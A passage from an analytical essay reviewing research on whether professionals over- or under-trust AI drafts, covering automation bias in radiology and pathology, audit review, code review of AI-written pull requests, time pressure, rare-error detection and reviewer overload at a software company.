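The form of the output explains part of the disagreement. A radiologist given a prediction such as "80% likely" still has to make a judgement, and she can keep her own opinion without rejecting anything. The mammogram readers received a finished category that they could adopt unchanged. Explanations also seem to matter. In *On humans and AI*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026) found that people facing a financial reporting dilemma followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation. When it did not, they seemed to discount the advice and sometimes reacted against it. A generated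 memo is a finished answer with its explanation attached, so it is closer to the output in the trials that found over-acceptance.

It may also matter whether people see someone else's finished answer before forming their own view. The auditors had the client's completed estimate in front of them, and some stayed close to it. The physicians with GPT-4 read each case themselves and could form an impression before consulting the model. The evidence for this explanation is limited because it compares different professions doing different tasks, and none of the medical trials gave doctors the same advice both as a probability and as a finished answer. Firms can control the order in which people see the AI's view and record their own, so changing it is a possible remedy.

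People rely more on advice when a task is difficult because they doubt themselves more. Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for predictions within 20 percentile points of the truth, an easy target. These participants were more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often than people with a harder target. In the Madrid trial, the assistant raised accuracy by about 44 percentage points in the most difficult quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 points in the easiest quarter. The direction is plausible, but the size is probably exaggerated because Cusacovich and colleagues classed a case as difficult if doctors without the assistant had done badly on it. Any case in which those doctors were unlucky would therefore count as difficult and then appear to benefit from AI.

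The AI error rate that researchers choose has an even larger effect on which mistake looks worse. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in the main set wrong. The next table shows what the very experienced radiologists' results would mean for 1,000 mammograms at different error rates, assuming the radiologists behaved the same way at every rate.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Wrong ratings after a wrong suggestion | Wrong ratings after a right suggestion |
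|---|---|---|
| 30% | 164 | 124 |
| 10% | 55 | 159 |
| 2% | 11 | 173 |

At the experiment's rate of wrong suggestions, more wrong ratings follow wrong suggestions than right ones. Once fewer than about a quarter of the suggestions are wrong, most wrong ratings follow right ones instead. So the experiment that people most often cite as proof of over-reliance implies that, with a reliable system, experienced readers would lose far more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. This is the best argument I can find in the medical trials for the view that professionals trust AI too little.

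The argument has limits. Radiologists who work with a reliable system would learn to overrule it less, as the hospital radiologists apparently did. A count of mistakes also gives them all equal weight, even though a wrong rating after a right suggestion may be a small disagreement between neighbouring categories and a wrong suggestion could hide a cancer.

Results from real screening suggest that readers can use a reliable system well. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, reviewed by Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two people, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial did not measure what readers did when the AI was wrong, but it puts a limit on how much harm their reliance on it can have done overall.

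### What experience protects against

In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the images correctly after a wrong AI suggestion, more than twice the share for inexperienced ones. They also rejected slightly fewer of the AI's correct suggestions (17.7% against 20.3%). At least for this task, they were better at telling good advice from bad, not simply more suspicious of the AI.

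Expertise has the opposite effect in some other work. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula's forecasts and did worse as a result. The same happened with the national security forecasters in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. The difference may be that a radiologist can see the evidence and has learned to recognise what it shows, whereas a forecaster's knowledge is little help in judging which of two predictions will come true. If so, experience would help reviewers catch mistakes they can recognise on sight, but could lead to worse decisions when it only makes them more confident.

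Expertise helps a reader spot some errors in a draft more than others. A senior tenancy lawyer with 20 years of practice will probably notice a memo that misstates the law on notice. But if the memo says a particular lease requires 60 days' notice when it requires 90, she is no better placed than a trainee to spot the error by reading the memo, though she may be more likely to suspect that the clause needs checking.

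Juniors appear to be at greater risk from wrong output. Liu and colleagues report that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with it more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Juniors also have the most to gain from AI. In the Madrid trial, the assistant raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points among the doctors who did worst without it and made no clear difference to the best. That comparison has the same weakness as the one for difficulty, because it sorts doctors by results that partly reflect luck.

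Experienced professionals may also lose skill after they start using AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In procedures done without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their clinics adopted an AI detector, and in 22.4% during the three months after. The researchers compared two periods without assigning anyone at random, so a change in the patients could explain the fall. If the AI caused it, the skill senior reviewers use to catch a machine's mistakes depends partly on how often they work without one.

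### A trial that could settle it

To find out whether professionals trust AI drafts too little or too much, researchers would need to count how often the same people reject correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, with the AI wrong about as often as a real tool is. They could give every reviewer the same cases and randomly assign reviewers to work alone, with a probability or flag, or with a finished draft that contains the same advice. The group working alone would show how many mistakes people make without the advice, as the hidden diagnoses did in Madrid. Judges who don't know which group a decision came from could then estimate the harm from each mistake. If reviewers with drafts did more harm by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, the view that professionals trust AI too little would hold for drafts. The trial would need enough senior and junior reviewers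 to compare them.

Trials with realistic error rates are hard to run because they require so many reviews. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a serious error and researchers want to detect whether one group misses 40% of these errors and another 50%. A standard calculation requires about 385 flawed drafts per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each group must therefore review more than 19,000 drafts, which is 100 each for nearly 200 professionals. If 30% of the drafts were flawed, 13 professionals per group, reviewing 100 drafts each, would be enough. This is a good reason for researchers to plant so many errors, but it also means that most of what they know about wrong advice comes from systems that make too many errors for any firm to keep using them.

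Large organisations could get round this by adding a few deliberate errors to the drafts their staff already review. Before a draft reached a patient or client, a second person would need to remove any error the reviewer had missed.

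## Is AI work checked less than a junior colleague's work?

A common complaint is that a partner who would go through a trainee's memo line by line will sign an AI's memo after reading it once. Checking the AI's memo less could mean spending less time on it and asking fewer questions, or it could mean finding fewer of its mistakes. She could spend an hour on each memo and still miss twice as many errors in the AI's.

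The complaint also assumes that seniors check juniors well, and research on auditing gives some reason to doubt that.

### How seniors review juniors

In an audit, a junior tests a sample of a client's invoices and writes up the work. A more senior auditor routinely reviews the file, adds questions and sends it back until the answers satisfy her. She has no time to repeat every test, so she uses what she knows about the junior to help decide where to look.

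Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The Effects of Familiarity with the Preparer and Task Complexity on the Effectiveness of the Audit Review Process*, found that reviewers who knew the preparer repeated less of the work. This can be a sensible use of a track record, but it can also mislead, as Tan and Jamal (2001) showed in *Do Auditors Objectively Evaluate Their Subordinates' Work?* Audit managers evaluated memos by outstanding and average subordinates, sometimes with the writers' names and sometimes without. Average managers rated the outstanding subordinates' memos higher only when they knew who had written them. Outstanding managers gave similar ratings either way.

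A junior colleague's reputation can create the same halo effect as a warm manner. A good reputation can get a weak memo approved, while a poor one may draw extra questions about a sound memo. Reviewers also differ in mental effort. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) reports that earlier research by Rich found that auditors who put in less mental effort reviewed their subordinates' work less critically.

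Software developers also review each other's work. A developer proposes a change to a shared program in a pull request, and another developer decides whether to accept it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 developers from 31 countries about these reviews. When a person had written the change, 77.9% said the author's track record influenced their initial trust, and 72.5% mentioned the author's familiarity with that part of the program. In addition, 52.6% said they handled difficult logic partly by trusting the author's reasoning.

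Newcomers have no track record to help them. Kovalenko and Bacchelli (2018) found that projects in three software ecosystems accepted newcomers' changes at rates 12–19% lower than other people's. Some of that gap probably reflects weaker work, but personal details can matter too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which acceptance patterns differed depending on whether reviewers could tell the contributor's gender.

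A senior also picks up clues from the draft and from the junior in person. A trainee who isn't sure about the notice period in a lease may write "I think" or mention his doubt when he hands over the memo. If he didn't understand the break clause, his paragraph about it will probably be clumsy. If the senior asks how he got to 60 days, he will either point to the clause or be visibly embarrassed. He also has a reason to be careful, because a careless memo could lower her opinion of him.

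### What an AI draft lacks

A partner who has read thirty memos by the same trainee knows that he is careful with dates and weak on tax. She can learn an AI system's strengths and weaknesses too, but that knowledge goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. The system's performance on one task is also weaker evidence of how it will do on another. A trainee who can explain a difficult break clause can almost certainly copy a date correctly, whereas an AI system may explain the clause well and get the date wrong.

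The developers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues seem to have based their trust in AI-written changes more on the person using the AI than on the tool. For these changes, 57.5% said that the expertise of whoever had prompted the AI influenced their trust, while 32.3% mentioned the tool's reputation. They also named fewer influences on their trust overall, an average of 3.76 compared with 4.33 for human-written changes.

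The lack of awkward passages may matter more, because the same amount of checking then finds fewer errors. Suppose a memo makes 40 statements, five of them wrong, and the partner has time to check ten. In the trainee's memo, four of the five errors are among ten awkwardly worded statements. In the AI's memo, the wording gives no clue to where the errors are.

| | Trainee's memo | AI's memo |
|---|---|---|
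| Wrong statements | 5 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Statements checked | The 10 awkward ones | Any 10 |
| Errors found, on average | 4 | 1.25 |
| Checks needed to find 4 errors, on average | 10 | 32 |

These numbers are invented. Real trainees make some mistakes in clear sentences, and an AI's errors may be more common in certain places, such as citations and figures, which a reviewer could learn to check first. But the example shows how a reviewer could give both memos the same attention, find less than a third as many errors in the AI's memo as in the trainee's, and think the AI's memo was better.

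Asking an AI system about its work is also less useful than asking a trainee. A trainee can usually remember whether he read the schedule to the lease. If the partner asks an AI system how it reached 60 days, it generates a new answer, which may be a plausible justification rather than an account of where the figure came from.

Developers seem to ask fewer questions about AI-written code than about human-written code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, using a language model to sort human reviewers' first comments by type. Attempts to understand the code, such as asking why the author had removed something, made up 31% of those comments on human-written code and 17% on code by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). In the survey by Rahman and colleagues,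 70.9% of developers said they would ask a human author to clarify difficult logic, while 50.0% said they would ask the person who had prompted the AI.

Reviewers sometimes get unhelpful answers from AI agents. In one conversation that Zhong and colleagues quote, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said it couldn't create pull requests. The exchange went on for 16 turns.

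Finally, the AI has no reputation to protect. Rahman and colleagues asked developers what would make them stop a review and ask for more information. Unclear ownership would stop 14.6% of them when a person had written the change and 29.3% when an AI had. They cited missing tests and confusing logic about equally often in both cases.

These gaps could lead a reviewer to check more because she finds nothing to reassure her, or less because she finds nothing to alarm her.

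### When the junior used AI

The comparison becomes harder if the trainee's memo came from an AI system. The partner then reads it as the trainee's work and judges it by his track record. She may conclude from the smooth prose that he now understands break clauses.

*Workslop* is a name for the worst of this material. Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells leadership coaching, introduced the term in 2025. In Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), they describe it as work that "appears polished but lacks real substance". According to BetterUp, 40% of 1,004 full-time desk workers in the United States believed they had received some in the previous month. The figure was 54% among managers and 38.5% among non-managers. Juniors may be passing AI drafts up to their seniors, or managers may simply receive more documents.

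The survey has some weaknesses. BetterUp sells services that are supposed to help with the problem, and its own infographic gives the sample as 1,150 people rather than 1,004. More importantly, respondents could report only the workslop they had noticed, so the figures leave out flawed AI drafts that readers accepted as sound, and those matter most for automation bias.

Some juniors may pass on an AI draft with few changes. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that when researchers edited abstracts for scientific papers, the less experienced ones tended to take the fluency of AI-written abstracts as a sign of quality and made fewer substantial edits. If trainees do the same, the partner may be the first person to examine the memo critically, even though she believes the trainee already has. Each may rely on the other to check it, as Skitka's pairs may have done in the simulator.

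A trainee also has a reason not to tell the partner that he used AI. 404 Media's *AI 'Workslop' Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that people thought colleagues who sent them workslop, or low-quality AI-generated work, were less creative, capable and reliable than before. If the trainee doesn't mention the AI, the partner may not be able to tell that he used it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help.

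People can check work differently when they know that AI produced it. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Tang and colleagues, with 28 participants, in which people who knew that a language model had written some code put more effort into certain kinds of checking and were better at repairing the code. This suggests that an undisclosed AI draft may get less scrutiny than a labelled one. But a label can't show how much of a mixed draft the AI wrote, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers may stop noticing labels when nearly every piece of work has one.

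Asking questions is still useful when the trainee has used AI, provided the partner asks the trainee and not the system. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, developers judging AI-written changes from newcomers gave more weight to whether the newcomer took part in the review than to the reputation on the newcomer's profile. A trainee who can explain where the 60 days came from has probably read the lease, even if AI drafted the memo.

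### What developers say they do

Researchers have compared professionals' reviews of human and AI work most directly among developers, who generally say they are harder on the AI work. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-written changes than in human-written ones, 24.3% reported the same and 10.9% reported more. To approve an AI-written change, 61.1% said they needed more evidence than for a human-written one, and 11.3% said they needed less.

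| Developers' answers | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Would block a change until they had resolved a remaining doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and make a note of the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
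| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Average number of methods used to check difficult logic | 3.03 | 2.90 |

Most of these developers were reacting to a tool they knew, while many of the auditors in earlier experiments may have hardly known theirs. About half of the developers had reviewed more than 40 AI-written changes, and trust dropped by about the same amount at every level of experience.

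The last row of the table is a reason for caution. Half of the developers said they applied stricter scrutiny to AI-written code, but on average they did not report using more methods to check it. The methods they reported were different. For AI-written code, more of them would run or inspect tests (65.0% against 52.1%) or rewrite part of the logic to see whether it held up (20.5% against 11.1%), and far fewer would simply trust the work. This may well be better checking, but the survey did not measure how many errors the developers found.

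Self-reports may also exaggerate the difference. The developers answered matching questions about human and AI work, which encourages people to contrast the two, and they probably knew that a careful reviewer is supposed to distrust AI. What professionals say about their standards can differ from what they do, as it did for the pilots who shut down a healthy engine.

### What the records show

Open-source projects keep public records of their reviews. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. In this table, "review comments" include any human comment that wasn't an instruction to an AI agent or automated tool. The averages are calculated from their counts.

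| | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| A person took part in the review | 2,896 (30.1%) | 1,718 (30.8%) |
| Only people reviewed it | 552 (5.7%) | 920 (16.5%) |
| Human review comments | 4,164 | 4,128 |
| Human review comments per change in which a person took part | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Instructions to AI agents | 1,647 | 72 |

People took part in reviewing the two kinds of change almost equally often, but they left about 40% fewer comments when they reviewed the AI's work. This seems to support the complaint that AI work is checked less.

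Part of the gap may come from how Duma and colleagues sorted the comments. A reviewer who finds a bug in a colleague's code writes that the loop stops one step early. If an AI agent wrote the code, she may instead tell the agent to fix the loop, which would count as an instruction and not as a review comment. Adding the instructions to the review comments gives 2.0 per AI-written change and 2.4 per human-written one, which shrinks the gap from 40% to about 18%. This overcorrects because many instructions are requests such as "run the tests again", so the true gap probably lies between the two figures.

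Even a precise count of comments would be a rough measure of checking. It would include a comment like "looks good to me" but miss a developer who studies a change for an hour and approves it without comment. Duma and colleagues also didn't adjust for the size of the changes, though a ten-line fix needs less discussion than a new feature.

The same study also found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written changes in popular projects had no recorded review. That figure has no human comparison, so it isn't evidence that AI work gets less scrutiny. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, 34.5% of human-written changes had no recorded review, against 28.9% of AI-written ones.

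Zhong and colleagues found that conversations in which people reviewed AI-written code ran 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, which seems to show the opposite. Both results can be true, because a reviewer could start fewer conversations about AI work and still have longer ones. Their average leaves out changes that nobody commented on. They also counted every comment, including the replies of AI agents, and about two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code went on after the first round of human comments.

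Longer conversations did not make changes to the code more likely. When people reviewed human-written code, 47.6% of conversations led to a related change after the first round of human comments, compared with 17.5% for AI-written code. The gap could reflect weaker reviews, but it could also reflect strict reviewers rejecting more of the AI's work outright, because Zhong and colleagues counted a conversation as having led to no change if the project closed the pull request without accepting it.

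In the records, people participated to a similar degree in reviews of AI-written and human-written code, but they gave more instructions and asked fewer questions when the code was AI-written. The records therefore don't show that reviewers neglect AI-written code more than human-written code.

### The same work under two labels

Experiments can remove the differences between human and AI drafts by giving people identical work and changing only the source label. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code correction. The study varied whether the correction was right or wrong, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the label attributed the correction to a person or an AI.

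Developers accepted more wrong corrections when the code was complex. The AI label had no statistically supported effect, and Singh and colleagues found no good evidence that it mattered more for complex code. A small effect could still exist, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the label by itself makes professionals careless. They fit the view that people check less when checking is harder.

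In an older experiment described by Rahman and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2020) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students as they reviewed code labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the changes labelled as the machine's slightly less often. The supposed machine author was an automated repair tool from before the era of language models, so the result is weak evidence of how people see today's systems.

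Studies outside software have found similar results. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2022), Vodrahalli and colleagues gave more than 1,100 online workers equivalent advice and told them it came from either an AI or a group of people. Participants' beliefs about which source was better at the task affected whether they used the advice at all, but those who used it gave it about the same weight whichever source they were told it came from.

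Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of them. The third is the most relevant to professionals because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They may have been unusually wary, though, because it took place soon after a scandal over childcare benefits in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

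Gaube and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI Say*, studied 265 physicians who read chest X-rays with the help of written advice. Human experts produced all of the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, while physicians with less experience of X-rays did not. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had. The radiologists' lower opinion of the AI did not protect them from errors in the advice, so a survey of their trust would have given a misleading picture of how much they relied on it.

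Whether reviewers treat AI work differently from human work may depend on how detailed it is. Commerford and Holman gave 98 audit managers evidence that a client had understated its reserve for insurance claims by $28 million. The evidence came from either a human specialist or the firm's AI system, with a brief or a detailed explanation of the method. When the explanation was brief, managers proposed smaller corrections for the AI's evidence than for the specialist's. A detailed explanation led them to rely more on the AI and less on the specialist, so the source made little difference.

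Commerford and Holman argue that people rely on simple cues, such as who did the work, when they have little else to think about. AI drafts usually contain plenty of detail, so if this explanation is right, the AI label should matter less for a four-page memo than for a one-line recommendation. More detail also made managers less willing to accept the human specialist's conclusion, perhaps because it gave them more to question, which complicates the view that a finished look lowers scrutiny.

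The main exception is work by Logg and colleagues, in which lay people gave more weight to an estimate when they thought an algorithm had produced it. None of the experiments with developers, civil servants, physicians or audit managers found that an AI label made participants less critical.

### The missing junior

These experiments don't directly test whether AI work is checked less than a junior colleague's, because they compared AI with an expert, a specialist, a group of peers or an unnamed developer. Seniors expect an expert to be right and a junior to need correcting, so they could treat AI and experts equally and still check AI work less than a junior's. For example, a physician who gives an AI's advice the same weight as an expert's may be giving it more weight than she would give a trainee's.

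The evidence from software has the same problem. Developers who said they trusted human-written changes more were probably thinking of colleagues with a track record, since most of them said they relied on track record. They might have answered differently if Rahman and colleagues had asked about a newly hired graduate. Many of the human-written changes that Duma and colleagues counted may have come from experienced contributors, who perhaps needed less review than juniors.

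The evidence therefore counts against the broad claim that professionals check work less because an AI produced it. But it doesn't settle whether senior professionals check an AI's draft less than a junior colleague's, because none of these studies gave them a complete draft to review as the work of one or the other.

A trial in a law firm could test this. Partners would review memos on the same questions about a lease, some written by trainees without AI and some by an AI system. The researchers would plant the same number of serious errors in each memo and randomly label it "trainee" or "AI". They would then record how many errors each partner found, how long she took and whether she opened the lease.

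If partners found fewer errors in memos labeled as AI work, whether AI or a trainee wrote them, they would be deferring to the machine. If they found fewer errors in the AI-written memos under either label, the text itself would be the cause, either because it looked finished or because it lacked the rough patches that help a reviewer find mistakes. To help separate these two explanations, an editor could smooth the prose of some trainee memos without correcting anything. If partners then found fewer errors in the smoothed memos but checked just as many statements, the smoothing would have removed clues to where the errors were, rather than made partners less willing to check.

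Some memos should also carry a third label, "trainee, with AI help". Many firms will soon receive more of these drafts than of either other kind, and a partner could treat them either as a trainee's work that needs correcting or as AI work that a trainee has already checked.

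## Do time pressure and volume make it worse?

A partner in a study can spend as long as she needs on each memo. At work, she may have a client call in ten minutes, another 40 memos to approve by Friday, and a tool that has made no mistake she knows of since spring. These are three different problems, though she might describe them all as being too busy to check. A deadline limits her time for one decision. A high volume limits her total time for all of them, even if nobody hurries her over any single memo. When errors are rare, she may miss them however much time she has.

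### A deadline on one decision

A person in a hurry may rely more on a machine because she has no time to check its answer. She may also have barely looked at the evidence herself, in which case relying more on the machine is often sensible, because its answer is the best information she has.

The pathology experiment that found a harmful switch rate of about 7% also tested time pressure, with the 28 experts making half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. A harmful switch meant following the AI to the wrong side of that threshold. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results. Rosbach and colleagues extended the analysis in 2026,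 so the two papers are one piece of evidence.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error after a harmful switch (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average movement towards the AI's estimate (0 = none, 1 = all the way) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average error of all estimates without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error of all estimates with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |

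Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. Neither finding is secure. There were only 19 cases of automation bias with the countdown and 19 without it. By a rough calculation, counts that small are compatible with a true rate under the countdown of anywhere from about half to nearly twice the rate without it. The difference in severity also depends on those 38 cases, and their errors varied so widely that the 8.4-point gap could easily be due to chance. The increase in reliance is better supported, because it draws on nearly all of the estimates and was statistically significant.

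The hurried experts with AI also made smaller errors on average than the unhurried experts without it. A system can therefore still be worth using when a deadline makes people rely on it more.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found a similar pattern among 129 members of the public. Participants saw pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether both showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. They changed their decision on 17.7% of pairs when they had two seconds and on 14.8% when they had ten. The system also improved their accuracy most when they had two seconds.

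When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten, relative to their accuracy before they saw its answer. The differences were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each speed, though the pattern looks like more over-reliance under pressure. The photographs had disappeared by the time the system's answer came up, so participants could check it only against their memory. When they had called their own answer a guess, they switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% when they had been sure.

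Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure over-relied more, and worked faster, when they saw the AI's answer before making their own decision than with other kinds of AI help. People without time pressure did not show this difference. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on an automated aid when time was critical. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure, mainly because hurried participants missed more targets. They were slightly less accurate with an automated aid than without one.

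Yet *Offloading Score* (2026), which compares programmers who had one hour for a task with others who had four, calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance "robust". It cites Hua and Rosbach among others. Those two studies' results on reliance fit that description, but neither found that people accepted wrong answers significantly more often under time pressure.

Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists' time pressure at work comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown for each image.

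### When errors are rare

People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a hand move round a clock-like dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour, even though the task was no harder. Psychologists call this a decline in vigilance.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even when they are fresh. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this effect among trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking out for hazards. The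 effect is likely in cancer screening and baggage checks because well below 1% of cases contain a target, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

One explanation is that people who rarely find something need more evidence before they will say they have found it. Up to a point, this is reasonable. Suppose an odd phrase turns up in 80% of memos with a serious error and in 10% of sound ones. If half of all memos contain a serious error, a memo with an odd phrase has an 89% chance of being wrong. If only one memo in 100 does, the chance is 7.5%, so a lawyer who follows up every odd phrase will find nothing wrong more than nine times in ten. She will learn to ignore odd phrases, even those that point to a serious error.

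Her attention may also drift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If the explanation in the title is right, the lawyer misses the odd phrase because she is thinking about something else, not because she considers it and dismisses it.

More time does not seem to solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Making them respond more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. Only mixing in short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done raised detection. It also led them to report more targets that weren't there, as one would expect if they now required less evidence.

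A more accurate tool can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. Those errors may also be different in kind. If a weak tool gets the client's name wrong, the lawyer is warned to check everything else more carefully. A better tool may get the name right but write 60 days instead of the 90 in the lease, with no obvious mistake to alert the lawyer.

When errors become rarer, reviewers can miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. At the rates Wolfe and colleagues found, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets when half the images contain one, and three of ten when 1% do. If a tool's error rate halves, more errors will get through only if reviewers become more than twice as likely to miss each one. So a higher miss rate alone is a poor reason to prefer a less accurate tool. But a firm that assumes its reviewers will still catch 93% of errors in the 1% case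 would expect fewer than one miss when it should expect three.

The comparison with visual search is limited because an airport screener knows what a knife looks like and can see it in the image, while a lawyer has to open the lease to find a wrong notice period. These experiments don't show how the rarity of errors affects a lawyer's decision to open it. They do give a reason to be careful with the trials in which researchers made 30% of the AI's suggestions wrong, because readers who see an error every few minutes may be more alert than they would be with a tool that is wrong once a month.

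### More drafts than reviewers can check

A lawyer who has ten hours a week to check 30 memos can spend 20 minutes comparing each one with its lease. If AI doubles the number of memos and she still has ten hours, she can spend that long on only half of them, however conscientious she is.

The most detailed record of this problem comes from a software company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer got into the company's code within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 changes a month, just over double the 21.2 of early 2025. The company also had more active developers, so its total output of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number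 of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

| Share of changes | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures don't necessarily mean that the reviewers became careless. If total output tripled while the share of changes with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%, the number of such changes still rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no person commented on roughly quadrupled. There were half again as many reviewers, so each commented on roughly as many changes as before. He and colleagues found the same pattern among individuals, with the typical reviewer still commenting on about three changes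 a month while approving twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read some of the silently approved changes carefully, but probably not most of the extra ones.

Changes that received a person's comments also took longer. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the rise in output, and at least about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more of its changes bypass this queue.

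### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of changes that the company accepted into its code hardly moved, and neither did the share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Managers might go further than the study and take these figures as proof that the lost reviews had been unnecessary.

The acceptance rate says little because reviewers who approve everything will also keep it high. The revert rate is more useful, but it combines three things. Let d be the share of changes with a serious defect, h the share of those defects that reviewers find, and n the share of the remaining defects that someone later notices and deals with by undoing the change. Then

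revert rate = d × (1 − h) × n

Very different situations can produce the same rate, as these invented figures show.

| | d | h | n | Changes with a defect that reviewers missed | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 60% | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Better code, weaker review | 5% | 20% | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| Same code, weaker review, fewer defects noticed | 10% | 20% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

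In the last row, twice as many changes carry a defect into the product, but the revert rate stays the same. This could happen if the people who used to spot problems after release are now busy with new work, or if developers fix defects with later changes instead of reverting the original ones. Even in the middle row, three times as many changes would mean three times as many missed defects.

He and colleagues also looked for repairs. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the extra fixes may only reflect more activity overall. The researchers could not use the records to link a fix to the change that had caused the bug. A flat revert rate makes an obvious disaster unlikely, but it doesn't show that reviewers are still catching the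 problems they used to catch, and it misses defects that take a year to cause trouble.

This evidence comes from one company with unlimited access to AI tools. The trials with doctors and auditors used a fixed set of cases, so they don't show what happens when the workload grows. AI can also reduce the workload, as it did in the Swedish breast-screening trial. Whether it overloads reviewers depends partly on whether an organisation uses it to produce more work or to share the checking.

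### Overload or bias?

Some people blame the lapse on managers, arguing that a firm that sets output targets without allowing time for review will get unreviewed work, and that it is unfair to call this a bias in the reviewers. The software company fits this description well. Its target counted changes accepted into the code, so an hour of careful review added nothing to the reviewer's own total. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI tools review and approve some changes automatically, which was a decision about procedure, not an individual's lapse.

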